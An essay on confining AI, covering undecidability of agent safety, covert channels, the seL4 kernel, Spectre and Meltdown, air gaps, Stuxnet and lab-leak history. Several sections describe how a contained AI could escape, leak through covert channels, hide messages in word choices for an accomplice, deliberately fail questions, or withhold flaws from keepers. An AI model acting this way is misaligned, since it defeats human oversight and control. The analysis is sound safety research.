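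Developers have mostly done the opposite. A language model by itself is a fixed, finite object, but Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, note that developers now connect it to a computer that runs the code it writes. They describe an agent that has a tool run one program and, when the result comes back, requests a dangerous one. The agent makes the dangerous request only if the first program finishes, so it has the same structure as HaltHarm. Restricting the tools would avoid the problem but make the agent much less useful.

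In theory, the prospects are better for an AI without tools. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so one pass through it always stops. In principle you could test it on every possible input, but an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values. For *L* = 300, about 37 characters of plain text, that is roughly 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

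Melo and colleagues propose instead to build AI from components already proved safe, joined by operations that preserve safety. This may be the most promising answer to the theorem, but Franco and Gershenson argue that agents which are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group, so someone would have to prove the combination safe too. Any proof also needs a precise definition of safe output, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

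Today's neural networks don't come with such proofs. CSER is right that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular AI, but it also accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice. Keepers of current models have to decide without a proof either way.

### Finite computers

Turing's result applies to an idealised machine with unlimited memory. A real computer with *M* bits of memory has only 2^*M* possible states. Without outside input, a program on that computer must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat forever. So for any real computer, the halting problem has a solution in principle.

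In practice this helps keepers very little. A memory of one million bits is tiny by modern standards, yet it has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Franco and Gershenson prove that even with limits on an agent's memory and running time, checking its safety is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

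A time limit is more useful. If keepers mean to run a program for one hour on a known input, they can first run it for an hour in isolation and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can always be much faster than this. An hour-long test may be practical. But an agent that reads web pages and messages receives inputs that nobody could have tested in advance, and it could behave well in every test and badly on one of those inputs.

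### Limiting what a program can reach

The best reply to the theorem is that a container doesn't need to predict what a program will do. The theorem does limit a filter that tries to recognise dangerous programs, because anyone can rewrite a harmful program in endlessly many forms that all do the same thing. But a computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever program it runs. Real containers may have flaws, but whether they do is an engineering question.

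However, the keepers want something from the machine. Fox repeats Chalmers's point that a completely contained machine can't help with any real problem. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that if people ask a superintelligence to invent a technology and then build it, the invention itself gives the superintelligence many ways to influence the world. The page compares checking that the invention does only what it should to trying to understand a machine made by aliens who had a strong incentive to trick us.

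The keepers therefore still face the problem of prediction for whatever they take out and use. How serious it is depends on what they ask for. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line without any information about the machine that produced it, but no comparable check exists for a new drug. The same web page calls boxing an advanced AI "rather quaint", because laboratories are eager to connect their systems to the internet. OpenAI isolated Astra's tests, which suggests that boxing still has some use, at least before release.

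### Yampolskiy's broader claim

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that no method can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car. When the passenger asks it to stop, a car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control it pulls over when that is safe, and under aligned control it drives to a rest stop because the passenger probably wants a toilet. Under delegated control it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy thinks that literal obedience is unsafe, that delegation leaves the AI in charge, and that anything in between trades some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

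His proof against explicit control is a paradox in which someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This shows that no machine can carry out every sentence phrased as an order. It has no bearing on containment, because a machine on an isolated computer stays there whether or not its instructions make sense.

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields, including control theory, economics and physics. Many of them, like the halting theorem, rule out a perfect or fully general solution. He accepts that people can make AI safer, but not 100% safe, and he considers anything less than that inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. No theorem establishes this last claim, which is a judgement about how much risk to accept.

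Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs, and Yampolskiy grants that safety researchers are correct, in theory, to reply that they can design a particular AI with the properties they want. He doubts that this will happen in practice. A leading machine-learning conference may have 10,000 attendees, and its safety workshop up to 100, or about 1%. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, their share of the work rises to 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. He concludes that there is roughly a 91% chance that we will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

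This number doesn't deserve much weight. Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first such system, and an AI built by people with other priorities is not "arbitrary" in the theorem's sense, which includes programs designed to defeat the checker. Yampolskiy makes a better point by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns against creating AI by methods that guarantee we won't understand the result, such as simulated evolution. Russell thinks we would have roughly zero chance of controlling a superintelligent black box. Neural networks are slightly less opaque than that, since their developers choose the architecture and the training data and can examine every number inside. But nobody writes those numbers by hand, so having a particular system to analyse helps less than it would with ordinary software.

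## What has computer security learned about confining programs?

In the early 1970s, computer scientists began to study how to limit what a program can access. At the time, many people often shared one large computer and might run strangers' programs.

### Lampson's problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, called a service, on confidential data. A service that calculates taxes, for example, has to see the customer's income. The customer can't withhold the figures, so he needs to be sure that the service can't pass them to its owner. A leak is harder to notice than a miscalculation because it generally leaves no evidence, such as a wrong answer.

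Lampson wanted to confine any program. He didn't mind if a program stopped working once confined, as long as it couldn't leak. Some leaks are obvious. The service might save the figures until its owner next used it, write them to a file he could read, or send him a message. An operating system can block leaks like these fairly easily once its designers have thought of them.

The service could still leak data in other ways. The owner has to receive a bill, so the service could encode some of the data in the amount. It could also vary how hard it makes the computer work, and a second program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because nobody built it to carry information.

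Other programs also affect the machine's speed, so a receiver would often misread the signal. In information theory, a one-bit signal that is read correctly with probability *p* can carry at most 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is zero when the receiver is only guessing (*p* = 0.5). For *p* = 0.51 it is about 0.0003, so a sender with a good enough code needs around 3,500 signals for each bit of the message. Adding noise therefore slows the leak but doesn't stop it, unless the signal has no effect on what the receiver observes.

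Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He thought this quite impractical, because a program calls on the operating system even to read a file. His second rule allows such calls if the other program is either confined as well or trusted not to leak. Making the operating system trustworthy then requires finding and blocking every channel through which it could leak information. Lampson believed that the number of channels was finite, but doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in even a moderately complex system. His argument that confinement was possible relied on six examples covering every kind of leak he could think of, so it may not hold for a program that can find others.

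Lampson proposed that the customer decide what goes into any channel that designers can't close. The customer can calculate the bill from published prices instead of letting the service set the amount. The operating system can slow the service down or make unnecessary disk accesses so that the load on the machine follows a pattern set in advance. Because this may be inefficient, he also suggested limiting how fast the channel can carry information if the customer can accept some leakage.

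Lampson's service had an owner outside to read whatever it leaked, but a covert channel is useful to a contained AI only if someone or something is reading the other end, such as an accomplice, another AI system or a copy of itself. Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing from one use to the next. A language model that starts every conversation afresh comes close to meeting this requirement, but an agent that saves notes for later runs does not.

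People confining an AI also have to stop it from changing things outside. Lampson set that problem aside because he thought computer scientists already knew enough about how to run an untrusted program without letting it alter other people's data. That may have been true in principle, but more than 40 years later Babcock and colleagues still found recent critical flaws in every major sandboxing product they checked.

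### How fast is too fast?

The US Department of Defense (1985) gave figures for tolerable leakage in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for rating computers that handle secrets. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel as "high" if it can carry more than 100 bits a second. Many computer terminals then ran at roughly that speed, and the department did not think a computer should be called secure if information could leak from it that fast. It considered channels below one bit a second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, it also wanted systems to be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect and deal with serious leaks.

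One bit a second is 86,400 bits (10,800 bytes) a day, or a few pages of text. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which might take up a terabyte in a large model. The table shows how long it would take to leak a terabyte at each of the department's three rates, and how long it would take to leak a strong encryption key, which is commonly 256 bits long.

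| Leak rate | Leaked in a day | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 1,080 bytes | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 10,800 bytes | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits a second | 1.08 megabytes | 3 seconds | 2,500 years |

A limit on leakage therefore protects well against the theft of a whole model. Even a thousand machines, each leaking a different part at one bit a second, would need about 250 years to leak it all. Both a thief and an AI trying to run itself elsewhere would need to get nearly all of the weights out.

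The same limit hardly protects a short secret. A key that unlocks something important can leak within minutes at a rate the department considered acceptable, and a 100-character plea for help takes 13 minutes. A slow covert channel can still be dangerous, so keepers who rely on a speed limit also have to keep short, valuable secrets away from the AI.

The thresholds are compromises. The department explained that many slow channels were deeply ingrained in the design of computers, and that closing them would make the machines worse for legitimate users. It based the threshold of 100 bits a second on the speed of computer terminals, not on what someone might do with the information. An administrator also cannot limit or record the use of a channel that nobody has found.

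### A kernel with a proof

The kernel is the central program of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Lampson's rules require people to trust it. seL4 is a very small kernel, and its developers have given unusually good reasons to trust it by producing a mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step.

The kernel's developers first wrote a specification, an exact description of what the kernel should do in response to every request. In 2009 they finished proving that the kernel's source code behaves only as the specification describes. *seL4*, an account of this work in Communications of the ACM, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, a language closer to the hardware. A further proof shows that the machine code the processor runs matches the source code. Other proofs show that in a system that obeys the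 specification, one program cannot change another's data without permission, take away its share of the machine, or learn its secrets. Together, these proofs mean that the code on the processor enforces this isolation, although not every version of seL4 has all of them.

The kernel gives the isolated programs only the access that its operators have granted, so nobody has to predict what they will do.

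The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. This is the developers' own account, but tests of another verified program had a similar result. Researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for cases in which CompCert, a verified compiler, translated source code into incorrect machine code. They found none in the version then under development, though they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

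The seL4 developers also report that, in the same period, they found small defects in every class of code and hardware behaviour that the proof took for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembler (in the version for ARM processors) are correct, that roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code set the machine's initial state correctly, and that the hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it. It also assumes that devices other than the processor and its memory manager either don't access memory directly or do so correctly. Large AI models run on specialised chips that normally have direct access to memory, so containing such a model would require extending the proof to the software that drives those chips.

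People also have to set the system up properly. If an operator gives a confined agent permission to write to the files of the program that monitors it, the kernel will allow those writes, and the container will be useless even though the proof is still valid.

The assumption about leaks is the weakest. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* describes a proof about information flow that covers the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C. The proof rules out leaks through anything the kernel stores, but not through timing, which Lampson's covert channel used. It could exclude every leak only if its mathematical model of the hardware included every path that information can take, and the developers write that they know it does not.

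### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two flaws in processors, Meltdown and Spectre, that showed how much could depend on that assumption. To save time, a processor starts some instructions before it has finished earlier ones. If it should not have carried out some of those instructions, it discards the results, but some data stays in a small, fast memory called the cache. This affects how long later operations take, and by measuring those times, a program can work out information that it has no permission to read.

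Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, used this to read the memory of ordinary computers, including passwords and other programs' data, at up to 503 kilobytes a second. That is about four million bits a second, some 40,000 times the rate the Department of Defense had called high. On some shared machines in the cloud, one customer could have read another's data. The flaw was in the hardware, so the attack didn't require any mistake in the operating system, and it affected Intel processors made since at least 2010.

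Spectre was harder to use, because an attacker had to tailor it to the victim's software, but it affected more kinds of processor. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes a program written in JavaScript, the language web pages use, that could read the memory of the browser running it. Browsers run such programs in a sandbox to prevent this.

seL4 was affected as well. In Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis*, the research group behind the kernel reported that Meltdown worked against it, that the kernel itself was vulnerable to Spectre, and that programs running on it could use Spectre to attack one another. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof. Its model of the hardware left out the path that the information took.

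The group had warned of this kind of problem. In September 2017, two of its members argued in *Your Processor Leaks Information – and There's Nothing You Can Do About It* that no operating system could be secure against timing leaks until manufacturers specified how long a processor's operations might take. The group had probably done more than anyone to prove a kernel secure, and it knew which assumption was unsafe, but its own kernel was still vulnerable four months later. Knowing that an assumption is false doesn't reveal how someone will exploit it, and an operating system can't replace the processor it runs on.

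The repairs involved some luck. KAISER, a change to operating systems designed to block a different attack, turned out to largely stop Meltdown, but it did nothing against Spectre. A year later, Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi, who had worked on the defences of Google's Chrome browser, still knew of no comprehensive fix in software. Their paper, *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), concluded that such leaks "are not mere bugs" because they come from the same techniques that make processors fast. Fixes could also slow systems down. Trustworthy Systems expected its Meltdown patch to slow seL4 noticeably, and described the performance penalty for one of the Spectre defences as very high.

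People containing an AI might put one sandbox inside another for protection, but if both run on the same processor, a flaw in that processor can undermine both.

Still, Meltdown only lets a program read data. Trustworthy Systems warns that reading can lead to worse, since a program that has learned a password may be able to use it. That danger is much smaller on a machine that holds no useful secrets and has no connection to any other. An air gap therefore looks like a better safeguard against this kind of flaw than cleverer software.

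### What people carry across an air gap

An air gap blocks network traffic, but somebody still has to bring in software and take out results. Stuxnet, malware designed to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, got in through people who were authorized to be there. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet*, the attackers infected the plant's contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's own, and the contractors eventually carried the software inside on their mobile devices and USB sticks.

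Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, studied Stuxnet's code together with the design of the Iranian plant it attacked. The plant's centrifuges were unreliable, so engineers had fitted a safety system with valves that isolated any machine in trouble and let the others keep running. The earlier version of Stuxnet took over this system's controllers, and the legitimate control program ran only when the malicious code allowed it to. The alarms and off-switches on an AI's container are also software, so they could be targets too.

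Stuxnet's attack would have been hard to notice from the control room. The operators' screens showed each isolated centrifuge as a grey dot, and grey dots were common at Natanz. Photographs of the Iranian president's visit in 2008 show two of them on a screen. Centrifuges there failed so often that a few more failures would not have looked like an attack. In 2007, somebody submitted a sample of the code to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, but no antivirus company understood what it was at the time. Langner concedes that it is still unclear how much damage Stuxnet did, because no information is available on how many controllers it infected.

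The attack on Natanz fits a wider pattern. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malicious tools then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. The oldest and newest were 15 years apart, and all of them used USB drives to move data across the gap. Researchers regularly demonstrate stranger methods, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one. The pattern seems to have continued. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal later used USB drives to steal information from European governments' isolated computers at least three times.

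Langner seems a little harsh in his view that people who responded to Stuxnet by emphasising air gaps had failed to understand the attack. The ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas said that air gapping offers extra protection but "is not a silver bullet". ESET attributes all 17 sets of tools to advanced groups, the kind that spend years on a target. About half of the tools could only bring information out, so the attackers could not send them new instructions. An air gap kept out less advanced attackers and made these groups' work slow and clumsy.

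ESET's record offers only limited reassurance about exotic channels. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send back automatically, and an isolated computer can't send them. Several of the tools had been active for many years before anyone exposed them, and a channel that nobody could detect would not appear in the record. Human spies also had little reason to try more difficult methods while USB drives worked so well. If keepers banned the drives, a contained AI would have a reason to look for another channel, though it would still need a receiver outside.

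Stuxnet had to get in without inside help and, at first, work unnoticed, whereas a contained AI starts inside, with people who watch it closely and want to take its work out. They can limit what leaves, for example by printing results instead of copying files, but they can't stop everything from leaving without giving up the results.

### Every useful answer is an output

Chalmers argued in 2010 that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them. Even if they only watch it, information leaves the container and affects what they do.

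In Lampson's terms, the AI's answer is a legitimate channel, but his remedy for such channels doesn't work on it. The tax service's customer can calculate the bill himself, so he doesn't have to let the service set the amount. But if the AI's keepers could work out its answer themselves, they wouldn't need to ask for it.

At the Department of Defense's tolerable rate of one bit a second, a covert channel would take nearly seven hours to leak a page of about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. Keepers who read ten pages a day from an AI let out almost three times as much data as that channel could carry in a day. Nearly all of it will be what they asked for, but the AI could hide messages in its choice of words. If it could choose between two equally good wordings at 20 places in a report, there would be 2^20 possible versions, about a million. An accomplice who knew the code could read a different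 message in each, while other readers saw only a good report. The plain content may well be a bigger risk than any hidden message, because people act on it.

Chalmers suggested keeping outside information from the AI, but developers already train today's language models on enormous quantities of human writing. He thought that imperfect isolation would still be worthwhile for early systems, which seems right. Because of the dilemma, a container can't be both useful and perfectly sealed, so its keepers have to decide how much to let through.

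Keepers can limit how much information an AI sends out by asking it for a formal proof. They write down a mathematical statement, and the AI produces a proof in a language that a computer can check. A program reports whether the proof is valid, and the keepers delete the proof without reading it. They have learned something that might have taken mathematicians decades, and the AI has sent out one bit. The AI could try to send more by choosing when to answer, but the keepers can release every result at a fixed hour, which is Lampson's remedy for timing. A thousand such questions let out at most 1,000 bits, enough for a message of 125 characters, and the AI would have to fail some of the questions on purpose to send it.

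The keepers have to trust the proof checker, even if they don't trust the AI. The seL4 developers use a checker designed to keep the code that people must trust as small as possible, and a separate small program can check its results. They think the checker is unlikely to be wrong, and tell anyone worried about their proof to worry about its assumptions instead. But their checker has mostly had to deal with unintentional mistakes. A checker that reads proofs from a capable AI might have to withstand input written to exploit it, so it needs a good container of its own.

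How useful this is depends on what the keepers want. If they want to know whether a theorem is true, it gives them almost everything they need. If they want to understand why it is true, they have to read the proof, and the output is no longer narrow. An AI could also write software together with a proof that the software meets a specification. The keepers would still have to take the software out and run it, but they would know that it did what they had specified. The proof would not cover anything they had left out of the specification, which might include timing, as it did in the seL4 proofs. Much of what people want from a capable AI, such as medicines or political advice, has no specification of this kind.

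### When AI looks for the flaws

All these containers have weaknesses that nobody noticed for years, partly because finding them takes skilled people a long time. Capable models are speeding up the search, as Astra's discovery of two unreported browser flaws suggests. Better searching helps both attackers and defenders, but an attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair nearly all of them and make sure that every affected machine receives the repair.

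Suppose a container has 100 flaws, and its keepers use AI to find and fix 95 of them. If the AI they then confine has an independent 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw, it will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If its chance for each is only 5%, that probability falls to about 23%. Fixing 95% of the flaws could therefore make the container fairly safe or hardly help, depending on how likely the confined AI is to find the rest.

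If the confined AI looks for flaws in the same way as the keepers' models, the five flaws that are left will tend to be ones that it also struggles to find. Lipp and colleagues and a researcher at Google independently found Meltdown after it had been in processors for years, which hints that separate searches tend to find the same flaws. But this is a single case involving human researchers, and a more capable model might search in ways that nobody else has tried.

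The people containing an AI have some advantages: they can read all the code in their container, search it for flaws before they put anything inside, and rebuild any part they don't like. But the model best able to find those flaws may be the one they want to contain. If they search with its predecessor, the new model may find flaws that the old one missed. If they search with the new model, they depend on it to report everything it finds, and they would need to know it was aligned before relying on that. If it withheld even one exploitable flaw, they would have a better container but more confidence in it than they should.

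Finding flaws faster also doesn't make every repair faster. Developers can correct software within days if they have to, but Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the processors. Operating systems could work around parts of the problem, though this slowed computers somewhat, and the faulty chips stayed in use. If AI finds many more hardware flaws, keepers may have to go on using machines they know are flawed, or stop work until they can replace them.

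Proofs might favour defenders more. An attacker who gets better at searching still finds nothing in code that has no flaws of the kind he is looking for, and seL4's record suggests that engineers can write such code. Such code has been rare because experts take so long to write the proofs. If AI models can do that work, keepers could verify far more of a container. They could even use a model they don't trust, since a good checker rejects a false proof. People would still have to decide what the proofs should cover. Verifying more software would not by itself have stopped Meltdown, because the proofs would have relied on the same faulty description of the processor.

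## How well have people contained pathogens and nuclear hazards?

Microbiologists and nuclear engineers have spent decades containing pathogens and radioactive material that can kill many people if they get out. Their record shows how well careful people can contain hazards that don't plan or try to escape.

### Four levels of laboratory

Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level, from BSL-1 to BSL-4. At BSL-1, people work with microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, and basic precautions such as hand-washing are enough. BSL-2 is for microbes whose diseases are treatable or rarely serious. Staff limit who comes in and use ventilated cabinets for work that could throw droplets into the air. A BSL-3 laboratory handles microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease. It stands apart from other laboratories, has an airlock, filters its exhaust air, and keeps its air pressure lower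 than outside so that air leaks in instead of out. BSL-4 is for deadly microbes, such as Marburg virus, that usually have no vaccine or treatment. People there wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or reach the microbes only through gloves fixed to a closed cabinet.

To choose a containment level, a laboratory should assess both the microbe and the work it plans to do with it, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026). So somebody has to estimate the danger before choosing the containment, as OpenAI had to do with Astra.

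### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Nobody knew whether these "recombinant" organisms would be dangerous. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of the work. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause.

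In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) agreed that scientists should plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Since the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", protection would start stricter and change as scientists learned more. The lowest of four levels required laboratory coats and banned eating at the bench. The highest required airlocks, showers on the way out and treatment of all waste. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the lowest level. Random pieces of mammal DNA, which might contain hidden viruses, needed the second highest. Some experiments had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

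The participants also planned to weaken the organisms themselves, using bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. Berg and colleagues thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but they insisted on rigorous tests of the weakened bacteria before scientists relied on them. A rough equivalent would be an AI model that could run only on its operators' hardware.

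The US National Institutes of Health turned the 1975 Asilomar agreement on recombinant DNA research into detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them before the end of the decade. Nobody has since documented an outbreak caused by the kind of organism that worried the conference's participants.

Some people think precaution worked here, because scientists stopped, agreed on rules before anyone was hurt, and carried on safely. But perhaps the organisms were never very dangerous, and nothing would have happened without the rules either. Berg and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. A clean record under strict rules fits both views. The record after the rules were relaxed is more informative, because weaker containment should have led to some harm if the organisms were very dangerous. American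 researchers also tested the danger directly in 1979, when they put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely or never became infected. I would bet that the hazard was small in most of the experiments.

 

Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for how to make decisions than for how well containment works. The decision to pause was also easier than the one AI companies face. Berg and colleagues noted that the new techniques had no practical use yet, so nobody lost customers during the pause.

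### Escapes from laboratories

Containing microbes already known to kill people is a harder test. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the wider community and 29 led to deaths.

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the world's last known natural case of smallpox. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Parker worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) concluded that she had undoubtedly caught a strain used there, but the investigators could not establish how it reached her. If it travelled through the air, the likeliest path was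 a service duct leading to the room where she used the telephone, but a visitor might have carried it on hands or clothes. The university disputed much of the report, and a court dismissed a prosecution against the university. The minister who published the report wrote that how the outbreak occurred "remained unexplained".

In February 1976, an inspector spent half a day at the smallpox laboratory on behalf of a government advisory group. The laboratory lacked the airlock, shower and changing room that the safety code called for. The group recommended approval anyway, partly because Henry Bedson, the professor in charge, had a reputation for care and personally supervised a small, named team. The inspector saw no smallpox work in progress and didn't check the laboratory against the code's list of requirements. Later that year, Bedson took on more teaching and administration and passed the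 experiments to a doctoral student who was not on the approved list. She told the Shooter inquiry that Bedson never supervised her work with live virus. By the summer of 1978, the laboratory was hurrying to examine 22 extra strains before its smallpox work ended, and some of the work took place outside the safety cabinet. Nobody had told the advisory group about these changes. If governments ever regulate AI laboratories like biological ones, inspectors will need to observe the work itself and return when it changes.

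Smallpox from a London laboratory had already killed two people in 1973, which is why the safety code existed. An earlier outbreak in the West Midlands, in 1966, had affected 73 people, and the first was apparently another photographer who worked in Parker's studio. Shooter thought the Birmingham laboratory was the likely source of that outbreak too, but found no sign that the university had held a formal inquiry. He concluded that "human skill and behaviour should not be relied on as a substitute" for physical barriers.

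In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, after someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. Nobody knows the true number, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Thirteen years later, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted what had happened.

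After the SARS epidemic of 2003, six laboratory workers caught the virus in separate incidents. In August 2003 a student in Singapore caught it while working with West Nile virus samples contaminated with SARS. In December a scientist in Taiwan, in a hurry to travel, cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection. The other four worked at one institute in Beijing, in early 2004. One student there had failed to kill the virus in a sample, which contaminated a microscope room and infected a second student. Another, who didn't work with SARS, passed it to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected five more people. Beijing had 11 cases in total.

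Foot-and-mouth disease, which mainly affects farm animals, escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England in the summer of 2007. A research institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and a damaged pipe between them leaked partly treated waste into the ground. Floodwater and construction vehicles then carried contaminated mud to farms. The outbreak infected 278 animals, led to the slaughter of 1,578, and cost an estimated £200 million. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the damage to the drains was already known, and each organisation blamed the other.

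In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that its staff had failed to kill anthrax bacteria before moving them to laboratories with less protection. Dozens of people may have been exposed, but nobody fell ill. The same year, CDC staff sent out a culture of mild bird flu without noticing that it also contained a deadly strain, which the receiving laboratory discovered. Garbuglia and colleagues also describe boxes of vials from 1946 to 1964, some containing smallpox, that turned up in an unsecured storeroom near Washington, again without harming anyone.

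In several of these cases the barriers worked, but people took the microbe outside them because they thought it was dead or harmless, or didn't know it was there. Cutter Laboratories in California made the same mistake in 1955, when it sold polio vaccine that still contained some live virus, leaving 164 people severely paralysed and killing 10. Matching containment to the estimated risk works only if the estimate is right. An AI developer could make the same mistake by wrongly judging a model safe and loosening its containment.

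### The influenza of 1977

The most widespread escape, which may not have been a laboratory accident, began in May 1977, when an influenza virus appeared in northeastern China. It soon spread around the world, mostly among people aged 26 or under. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared one of its proteins with those of older strains and found that it differed from some strains of around 1950 in only four of 566 amino acids. An influenza virus circulating naturally would have changed much more in that time, so somebody had probably kept this one in a freezer.

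Dhawan and colleagues treat the case as a confirmed laboratory accident. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is a more likely cause. Soviet and Chinese scientists were testing vaccines made from live, weakened influenza, and many samples from the outbreak had a trait typical of such vaccines. The virus also appeared in three places in China almost at once, which would be odd for a single accident. A leading Chinese virologist privately attributed the outbreak to trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. But that account is second-hand, and Rozo and Gronvall accept that the evidence can't settle the question or completely rule out a biological weapon.

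If the outbreak came from a vaccine trial, people released the virus deliberately and misjudged how far it would spread. In that case, it would be hard to name a laboratory accident that certainly started a pandemic. The origin of Covid-19 is also unsettled. A World Health Organization advisory group considers natural spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but cannot exclude a laboratory incident (Dhawan et al.).

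### How often do laboratories leak?

American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. About 10,600 people had permission to work with the most dangerous agents in 2010. If that number was steady over the seven years, about one infection occurred for every 6,800 worker-years.

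Rates like this are probably too low, because they depend on people reporting their own mistakes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list of such events incomplete, partly for that reason. The exact number of laboratories is also unknown. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of BSL-4 laboratories worldwide from 43 to 110.

Estimates of the chance of a pandemic are far less certain. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make microbes more dangerous, describes two estimates based on the same data. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated one pandemic in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Ron Fouchier, who had done such experiments on bird flu, accounted for his laboratory's special precautions and estimated one in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier's figure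 is more than twice the age of the universe, so no safety record could come close to confirming it.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in this type of research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Over 50 years, the chance is between 0.8% and 33%. A risk that looks negligible for one laboratory in one year can become serious when many laboratories run for decades, and the same would apply to AI containers.

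### Can good organisations prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one fault leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow thought the two features make conflicting demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures and central control.

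He also thought that safety devices could cause accidents by making a system more complex. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers had added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the fuel melted.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. On a carrier's deck, planes land close together among fuel and explosives, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers credited the good record of these "high-reliability organisations" to leaders who put safety first, plenty of backups, constant training, and letting the people closest to a problem make decisions.

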